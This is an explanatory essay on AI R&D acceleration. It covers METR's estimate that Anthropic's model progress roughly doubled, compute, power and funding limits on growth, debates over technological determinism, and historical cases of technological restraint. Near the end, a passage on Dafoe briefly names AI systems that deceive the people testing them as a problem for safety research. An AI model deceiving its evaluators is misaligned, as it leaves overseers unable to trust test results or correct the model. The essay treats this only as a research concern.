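With its public tests running out, METR turned to Anthropic's internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people did the work and held some fifteen interviews. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free during the work. The evaluators neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

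METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all the evidence together, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

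Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted about equally well. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate was only 1.4. Anthropic may have progressed slowly before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger. However, METR thinks its figure could be too low if companies automate more of their research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

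Much of the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models make that view much harder to defend.

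Anthropic's training compute had not been growing any faster than before, and METR was confident that compute did not explain the result. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, an estimate it called subjective and very uncertain. On that estimate, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told its staff that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

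In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported a far larger gain, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight. People voted with emoji reactions, and a person who works much faster may still wait days for a training run to finish.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR had already acknowledged in its report that readers would have to trust its judgement much more than would be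 ideal. One reason to trust it somewhat is that, according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But Anthropic also decided which records METR could see, and members of the team disagreed about what those records meant.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant overall speed-up of its own AI research in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, its flagship model. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article on the report, describes the evidence, which included a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but staff could hand over only 11.9 per cent of code changes to it entirely in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April.

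DeepMind also tracks an internal index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, up from 0.091 before. This 30 per cent increase was not statistically significant, so it could be a real speed-up or chance. A 30 per cent speed-up would match the low end of what METR thought possible at Anthropic. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more investment and compute, not to AI-driven research.

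Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of DeepMind in August, gave the Financial Times a different explanation. He attributed his company's faster progress to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He was using the term loosely, for AI that helps people build its successors. Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports that he intended to keep humans overseeing the process. The October report is stronger evidence, because it contains measurements, while a chief describing how his company caught up with its rivals has an incentive to sound upbeat. But Google has released more models since that report, and he may have had newer results in mind.

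### What could end the growth without anyone deciding to end it

AI's growth could slow without anyone choosing to stop it, because developers may run short of time, chips, power or money. Each shortage would slow growth in a different way.

#### The length of training runs

Part of the growth in training compute has come from training each model for longer, and there is a point beyond which this stops paying. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, but then it has to use older methods and older chips. Suppose methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, so that every year of delay multiplies the value of a day's training by e^g. A run of length T that ends on the fixed date then produces an amount of useful training proportional to

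T · e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training 3 times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Together that is a factor of 4.05 a year, so g is about 1.4 and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. On that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range for the date is August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing made up the difference, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Companies can make up the difference by using more chips, either by building training sites faster or by spreading one run over several sites. If algorithms improved 9-fold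 a year instead of 3-fold, the limit would fall to less than five months, because companies would gain more by waiting for better methods.

#### Chips

Training compute has been growing 5-fold a year and the total computing power of new chips 2.5-fold, so the largest training run takes up a growing share of the world's AI chips. To estimate how long this could go on, assume that both rates hold, that total chip capacity grows at the same rate as sales, and that the largest run today uses 2 per cent (an invented figure) of the calculation the world's AI chips can do in a year. The share then doubles every year, because 5 divided by 2.5 is 2, and it takes log₂(L/s) years to rise from s to any limit L.

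The table shows the answer for three starting shares and two limits. A developer that owned a quarter of the world's AI chips and used half of them for a single run would reach the 12.5 per cent limit. Reaching the 100 per cent limit would take all the world's AI chips.

| Largest run's share today | Years until it reaches 12.5% | Years until it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 2% | 2.6 | 5.6 |
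| 5% | 1.3 | 4.3 |

If the estimate of the starting share is off by a factor of two, the crossing moves by only a year. After the crossing, growth would slow to the rate at which chip makers expand, and the doubling time would lengthen from about five months to nine.

A chip shortage could come earlier, because serving customers uses the same chips as training new models. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Companies short of chips have to choose between serving paying customers and training the next model. High prices would encourage chip makers to expand, but new factories take years to build.

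#### Power

AI already draws tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt each, enough for roughly a million American homes. A site of that size takes about two years to build, so anyone hoping to open one in early 2028 must already have started.

Construction plans therefore give some warning of a slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site in November 2026 was Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips. Two more doublings would bring the record to 6 million by January 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by then, more than twice today's record but well short of the trend. A rival may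 be building a larger site that outsiders haven't identified, and companies can train across several sites, so this is at most an early sign that the largest sites are growing more slowly.

#### Money

Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, so money may be the most important limit. If training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 billion in two years, $43 billion in three and $150 billion in four.

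The companies that build the data centres are already spending on that scale. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, which was 118 per cent more than a year earlier and almost as much as in the whole of 2024. Their capital spending over the first nine months of 2026 equalled 2.3 per cent of American GDP, although some of it went abroad. Perhaps only one earlier American investment boom, the railway building after the Civil War, was as large.

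Until recently, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle could pay for their AI expansion out of the cash their businesses brought in. They now spend more than that, Google for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. To cover the difference, they have to borrow, use savings or raise money from investors, so the pace of AI growth now depends partly on whether lenders and shareholders keep funding them.

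Analysts expect the five companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. If spending kept growing as it did over the past year, the total would be nearly $1.9 trillion, so unless "well over $1 trillion" means something close to that, the analysts already expect growth to slow. Understanding AI still considers the case for a bubble weaker than it was a year ago, because AI revenue has grown faster than investment. Continued revenue growth would let companies keep spending without new lenders. If revenue stalled, they could cut their chip orders within months, though the chips they already owned would keep running.

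#### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

AI progress may also slow on its own. Part of the acceleration since 2024 came from companies moving compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward success. Companies used very little compute for this at first, so they could increase that amount far faster than their total compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can only grow as fast as the total does. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's study suggests that this had not happened at Anthropic by October 2026.

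### Could AI-assisted research make up for scarcer compute?

Better algorithms can replace some compute, since a method that trains a model twice as efficiently has about the same effect as twice the chips. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, for a combined growth of about 15-fold. If chip supply limited compute growth to 2.5-fold, algorithms would have to improve 6-fold a year to keep the total at 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 1.6 times as fast as before.

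METR's result suggests that AI can already speed up research by more than that. If capabilities rise in proportion to the logarithm of combined growth in compute, algorithms and data, and Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast while its compute grew at the old rate, its algorithms and data must have been improving roughly three times as fast as before. This estimate is rough because it applies Epoch AI's industry-wide figures to one company, and the range for algorithmic progress alone runs from 2-fold to 6-fold a year. Even so, AI-assisted research might be able to compensate if the growth rate of compute halved.

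Evidence from inside the laboratories points to a gain of about the same size. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research this implies. Because coding is only part of the job, someone who used to spend half the day writing code and now writes it eight times as fast finishes the same work in 56 per cent of the time, a speed-up of about 1.8. Kwa's economic models, which assume that code quality has not changed, all gave figures above 2. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

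But research also uses compute. Researchers test new methods by running experiments, and an AI assistant that suggests ten times as many ideas helps little if there are only enough chips to test one of them. If chips became scarce, companies would have to divide them between training, experiments, customers and the AI systems doing the research, so a shortage would slow the work that is supposed to make up for it. A long decline in research productivity like the one Bloom and colleagues found in other fields would add to the problem, because the speed-up from AI would have to keep growing just to hold the pace of progress steady.

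METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic, including a shortage of compute for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic's supply of compute was also still growing, and nobody has yet observed AI-assisted research continuing while compute growth halved.

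According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation of METR's data suggests that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. In October 2026, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave the consultancy Gladstone AI a similar estimate of 3 to 12 months, provided that governments did not intervene. Such extrapolations assume that no bottleneck appears, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

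## Is technological change inevitable?

Forecasts of AI's growth assume that people will keep paying for it and that governments won't step in. Technological determinists think such assumptions are usually safe, because technology follows its own logic. Few scholars call themselves determinists today, and critics mostly use the label as an insult. But the idea persists, partly because its best version doesn't assume that technology has a will.

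### A fixed order of progress

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a bleak account in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954. The book is about *technique*, his term for every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, in offices and advertising as much as in engineering. He argued that once anyone can measure which of two methods works better, nobody really chooses between them. He also thought that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and grows geometrically, since a discovery in one field sets off others elsewhere. Ellul meant this as a warning, and explained in the foreword to the American edition that it would happen if people gave up their responsibility for values.

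In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner considered the narrower question of whether technology develops in a fixed order, and thought it largely did. He noted that inventors often make the same invention at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps far ahead of its period, and that experts can predict it reasonably well. In his view, the order exists because each step requires both the relevant knowledge and industries capable of making the parts, such as the accurately bored cylinder a steam engine needs.

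Heilbroner thought determinism was strongest in a particular period, when markets had unleashed technical change and the institutions that might guide it were still weak. Kevin Kelly, who believes that materials set the pace of Moore's law, also qualifies his determinism. In *The Inevitable* (2016) he wrote that the telephone was bound to come but the iPhone was not.

### Simultaneous invention

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes close to inevitable once a culture has the necessary elements, because every generation has enough able people to combine them. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing from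 264 cases he had examined with Elinor Barber that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

Merton's counts also fit a weaker conclusion. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to blindfolded men picking apples. Suppose that many discoveries are ripe at a given time, that people find each one μ times on average, and that chance alone decides who finds what. The share that people find exactly k times is then

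e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

Price set μ at 1 and compared the result with Merton's cases.

| Independent discoverers | Expected among 1,000 ripe discoveries | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | not countable |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The match is close except in the last row, probably because some problems attract far more people than others. If the model is roughly right, people missed as many ripe discoveries as they made exactly once. Only about 42 per cent of the discoveries they did make were multiple. Merton would have answered, fairly, that the record hides many multiples because researchers drop a project when someone else publishes first. People may also make the missed discoveries later. But the model still leaves much more room for delay than a long list of simultaneous discoveries suggests.

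These discoverers also had similar intellectual backgrounds. Newton and Leibniz, for example, had read many of the same mathematicians. Their independent development of calculus is good evidence that mathematics did not depend on either one alone, but weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had been paid or allowed to do mathematics.

### "The future of AI is already written"

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, applied this kind of evidence to AI. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. In this comparison, people can put up barriers, but these only delay the water from reaching the valley floor.

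Barnett and colleagues start their argument from physical constraints. Every invention rests on earlier ones, so nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. They call this web of dependencies the tech tree, and think that people discover it rather than design it. Inventors follow quickly once the earlier steps are in place. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

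When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, monumental buildings and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Economic incentives determine whether people can refuse a technology. The founders accept that regulators held back nuclear power, but say this was possible because coal and gas can also heat a home. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several countries built them. Human cloning seems to them to be an exception, but they argue that one generation of restraint proves little because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

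They think AI fits this rule better than almost anything else, because a machine could in principle do any task, and a country that refused to adopt AI would soon fall far behind. They expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that helps them, because a vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, while robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

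Drago's reply, *Technocalvinism*, is named after Calvin's doctrine of predestination and starts with evidence from isolated societies. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but had no carts, even though the Maya built long, straight, raised roads. Historians often explain this by the lack of draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods rather than pull carts. If the historians are right, the case is still evidence against one fixed path for every society. But the cause would be geography, which supports the founders' claim about physical constraints and gives little support to Drago's claim about choice.

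Drago's better objection is that the essay's claim narrows. The essay opens by claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, but by the end the claim covers only technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago considers even this impossible to test, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up can't have been very advantageous. A fair test would have to judge the advantage before anyone knew the outcome. AI would probably count as having such an advantage, since governments and investors already treat it as decisive, so the founders can keep the narrow claim even if the broad one is wrong.

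Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for decades before either could compete with fossil fuels. Both now can, as one would expect from Wright's law. Although solar panels were always on the tech tree, as the founders could reply, the subsidies made them cheap sooner, and timing matters a great deal in climate policy.

Mechanize has a commercial interest in its conclusion. Its *How to fully automate software engineering* says the company's immediate goal is to supply the realistic practice environments that AI models need for reinforcement learning, and the October essay ends with a job advertisement inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago objects that nobody needs recruits for something that will happen anyway. The founders answer that they want automation sooner because, among other benefits, new cures could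 greatly extend the lives of billions of people now living. But in saying so they concede that people can change the date, and that doing so matters enormously.

Kulveit raises a different objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He accepts that humanity doesn't currently act as a well-coordinated agent, but says the founders ignore the possibility that it could become one. He sees a trend in that direction, and a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its own route through the tech tree.

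### How close study finds choices

From the 1980s, many sociologists and historians tested technological determinism by examining how particular machines came to be designed as they were. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's 1984 study of the bicycle became the model for this approach, which they called the social construction of technology. In the 1870s, young athletic men admired the high-wheeled bicycle for its speed and danger, while many women and older men considered it unsafe. Pinch and Bijker argued that these groups were in effect looking at two different machines, so engineering alone couldn't settle whether the design worked.

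The air-filled tyre shows how such disputes ended. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, laughed at it. When riders with air tyres began winning races, the cyclists came to see the tyre as a way to go faster. By the end of the 1890s, the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle had become the standard. Pinch and Bijker showed convincingly that the bicycle's design remained unsettled for about two decades. A determinist can still find support in this outcome, because the racing cyclists changed their minds after the air tyre proved faster.

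The historian Thomas Misa has warned that once a design wins, the alternatives disappear from the record, so the outcome looks inevitable. For example, Ruth Schwartz Cowan's history of household technology, *More Work for Mother* (1983), describes gas refrigerators that had no moving parts and ran silently. Electric ones prevailed partly because General Electric and other large companies put far more money into developing and selling them, though people would have had refrigerators either way.

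The political theorist Langdon Winner thought technology shaped society a good deal, and blamed people for letting this happen without thinking, which he called sleepwalking. His paper *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed around 1950. It suited large farms that could afford it, and it eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Farmworkers' representatives later sued the university for spending public money on a machine that served a few private interests. Many people dismissed them as opponents of progress, although their complaint was about which machine the public had paid for.

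### How competition limits choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now head of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to explain why both sides seemed to have good evidence. In his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*, he observed that scholars who study individual decisions tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose, a split Misa had noticed in the 1980s. Dafoe thinks both are right at their own scale. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he compared the second group to a scientist who notices that the sea rises and falls with the Moon. A colleague who studies how wind makes ripples would be wrong to dismiss that finding, even if nobody can yet explain it.

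Dafoe proposes competition as the mechanism that earlier writers who found patterns in technological change had lacked. An old argument against determinism was that technology merely opens a door. He replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". At first, any group can ignore a new technology. But if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must either adopt it too or gradually lose land, trade or money to groups that did. People also foresee this and adopt early, before they suffer losses. Everyone still makes real choices, but over the long run the technologies that bring power spread.

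This is the strongest form of the inevitability claim because it explains, without appealing to a mysterious force, why people adopt things that make them worse off. Dafoe's later work with MacInnes and Garfinkel extended the idea to whole states. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises it, "what is effective becomes mandatory" under competition, so a seemingly beneficial invention can lower human well-being by making unequal states more competitive. Marxist writers had reached a similar position earlier. Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, argued that better technology raises a society's chance of surviving economic and military conflict. Because his claim is about probability, it allows exceptions that a law would not.

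Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government brought gunmakers under central control and paid them not to make guns. For some two hundred years no rival was able to exploit this. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demanded trade, and said he would return with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that Japan could fall so far behind only because it was an island.

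Qing China faced similar pressure from the same Western powers as Meiji Japan but responded differently, and comparable changes came about thirty years later. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Japan modernised its state and China failed to, and argue that states differ in their ability to modernise under threat. Dafoe's theory can accommodate China, since groups that fail to adopt are supposed to lose out. But because the theory allows for both outcomes, it can't predict what a particular country will do.

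Competitive pressure also varies. According to a research summary on the website PoliSciData, countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among many states and competition between them is stronger. Changes in the distribution of power come before changes in adoption, which suggests that the former help cause the latter. Dafoe also said that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era. If so, competition forces adoption to varying degrees, and anything that makes rivals less threatening to each other would give each of them more choice. Whether AI companies or governments could arrange this is a separate question.

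### What "eventually" leaves open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a conditional version of the claim that technological change is inevitable, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if efforts to develop science and technology don't effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A civilisation that collapsed or permanently stagnated would not meet this condition. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that Bostrom considered continued technological development likely but not guaranteed.

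The conjecture is about where development ends up, and it implies nothing about dates. Suppose that inventors work on a technology and succeed at a constant rate of h per year. The chance that they have succeeded by year t is

1 − e^(−ht)

which gets as close to 1 as one likes, for any h above zero, if t is large enough.

| Success rate per year | Average wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years | Chance eventually |
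|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 39% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 200 years | 5% | 22% | 100% |

Bostrom's conjecture would be true in all three rows. Money, talent and law affect which row a technology is in. The conjecture can fail if effort dwindles, even if nobody formally stops. If an annual success rate of 0.05 halved every ten years, the chance that anyone would ever succeed would be about 51 per cent. Frontier AI has large budgets, so it presumably belongs near the top of the table, and a modest cut in effort might delay a given capability by only months or a few years.

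Even when an invention is inevitable, it may be uncertain who will own it. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design the same day. The world would have had telephones either way, but Bell received the patent. Who comes first could matter a great deal with weapons or very capable AI, which is why Amodei worries about authoritarian states building AI first.

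The form a technology takes is also open, at least for a time. Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre (2018) argue in *Which Way?* that governing progress is largely a matter of choosing its direction, and that this takes values and political judgement as well as expertise. They note that military and security work receives more public investment in science and technology worldwide than any other area.

Dafoe is more doubtful about how far anyone can steer technology. In the interview, he pointed out that a person who wants to favour one technology over another must first identify two that are both within reach, which is already valuable commercial knowledge, and then foresee the effects of each. Some of the effort would also replace work that the market would have done anyway. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers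 worried about AI safety helped develop it, but he suggested that companies might have developed it two years later without them, because they needed it for their products. He still supports safety research and thinks it should concentrate on problems that the market won't solve in time, such as AI systems that deceive the people testing them. His model is the seat belt, which people could in principle have invented before the car, so that drivers would not have had to wait decades for it.

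Finally, people can invent a technology without using it widely, as with Mexico's wheeled toys and nuclear weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues cite as evidence that humanity can't control a decisive technology, but none has used one in war since 1945. Barnett and colleagues also grant that delaying or regulating the use of a technology may be possible. That is a large concession for policy, because most AI proposals concern its timing, safeguards or use, and few call for giving it up forever.

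### Inevitability as a political argument

Politicians rarely go into these distinctions. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses, many of them from technology companies, gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach chose early hearings because Winner had argued that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when it is first introduced, before investment and habit fix the choices.

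The three recurring themes were AI's inevitability, its enormous benefits, and its importance to American values and power. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle because anyone could send AI software around the world "at the press of a button". Senator Cory Booker had used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, noted that some experts wanted a pause in AI development, but told the hearing, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the situation to a gold rush.

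Dally's point holds for software that companies have already published, but not for models that nobody has trained yet. Training those models takes large numbers of the chips his own company sells, which can't be sent at the press of a button. Leach also notices a tension in the industry's case, since the same witnesses who present AI as unstoppable warn that regulation could stall it. The two claims are compatible if the witnesses fear that American rules would give other countries the lead, but then the argument is about who develops AI, not whether anyone does.

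Leach concludes that the belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out slowing AI down, but the hearings can't establish that. Leach read the transcripts for common themes, which can show that witnesses and senators talked alike but not who persuaded whom. Blumenthal may have been making an accurate political forecast, since no pause followed. He also supported strict rules, and in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. The evidence fits a narrower conclusion, that talk of inevitability removed a pause from serious discussion while other rules were still considered.

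Critics of determinism have long worried that citizens who believe a technology is unavoidable have little reason to debate it. Dotson (2015) builds on earlier work that treats determinism as antidemocratic, and applies it to "permissionless innovation", the idea popular in Silicon Valley that people should be free to introduce new technology without asking first. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observed that the belief that technology drives history has real consequences whether or not it is true.

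Fisher and Severini trace the belief that AI-driven change is inevitable to assumptions about history. Forecasters who expect AI to transform society must assume that machines can be intelligent, that very long historical trends are a sound basis for prediction, and that technological progress will stay exponential. The historian Henry Adams reasoned similarly in the 1900s, when he extended the doubling of coal production to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini are right that technical expertise alone can't settle questions about the long run. But whether machines can be intelligent has become less important for policy, because a model that can finish work that takes a skilled person many hours matters to a government whether or not philosophers would call it intelligent.

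Their most important point is that if companies and states believe that AI as capable as people is certain to arrive, each has a strong reason to get there first, and their race makes its arrival more likely. MacKenzie found something similar with supercomputers and missiles. This adds a second source of pressure to Dafoe's mechanism, because a country may race against progress it only imagines a rival has made, as well as against real progress. Better information about the rival could relieve the pressure from imagined progress. It would increase the pressure from real progress, which only limits that also bind the rival would help reduce.

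## Have societies ever given up or delayed useful technologies?

Societies have often held back useful technologies, and a few of those decisions have lasted for decades. Technological restraint means deciding to delay, limit or give up a technology that people could develop. Cases in which people gave up almost nothing are weak evidence about AI, so the most important cases are those in which somebody stood to gain a lot by going ahead. Barnett and colleagues, who think AI's future is already determined, expect restraint to fail whenever a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

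### Two surveys of restraint

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collected technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He has put his longlist at about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis. He also scored how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to very advanced AI, though he calls those scores subjective.

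He defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it, but his list also includes delays that nobody decided on. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

The cases of deliberate restraint are more useful. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with about 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would predict from self-interest, and better than people at the time often expected.

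Some of his explanations need checking, such as his claim that treaties ended the American weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. The United States stopped seeding clouds over Vietnamese supply routes in 1972, after journalists exposed the operation, and the treaty against such warfare did not open for signature until 1977.

The other survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. Its founder made the general case in an essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which lists valuable technologies that she guessed people had slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics. For example, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Her list also includes human cloning, genetically modified food and new recreational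 drugs.

Grace thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume, because small obstacles often stop valuable work. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though hundreds of thousands of Americans were dying of bacterial illness each year. She also criticises the habit of treating any pressure, however small, as irresistible and any temporary delay as worthless.

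AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower test, counting only cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would have fallen mainly on others. Researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related work, then study the promising ones. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the researchers have investigated: nuclear power in some countries, geoengineering, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

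Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, yet climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines to the public more than a month sooner, but researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

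AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that strong social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules back them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would probably lose its standing in medicine and might go out of business. Regulators have reason to be cautious because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

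Norms can also collapse quickly. Climate scientists treated geoengineering research as close to taboo until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than 20-fold.

According to AI Impacts, the biggest weakness of its cases is that few people could have kept the gains for themselves. Vaccine makers would have saved many lives by finishing two months earlier, but it isn't clear that they would have sold much more vaccine. The benefits of cooling the planet would be spread across everyone. Something worth a trillion dollars to the world may be worth only a few billion, or less, to anyone in a position to act.

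### What the surveys can't settle

Both surveys searched for cases of restraint, so neither can show how common it is. Nobody knows whether Maas's 160 candidates come from a pool of a few hundred dangerous or controversial technologies or from tens of thousands. Maas replies that the search also misses many cases. People remember new weapons and failed treaties better than proposals that nobody built. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, reasoning that governments would otherwise have raced to develop it.

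He is probably right that people overlook many cases. But nobody has measured how many, or how much the surveys are biased in the other direction because they look for restraint. The lists therefore show that restraint has happened, but not how likely it is in the next case. Lists of successes also can't show what made restraint succeed, because a condition common to every success may be just as common among the failures.

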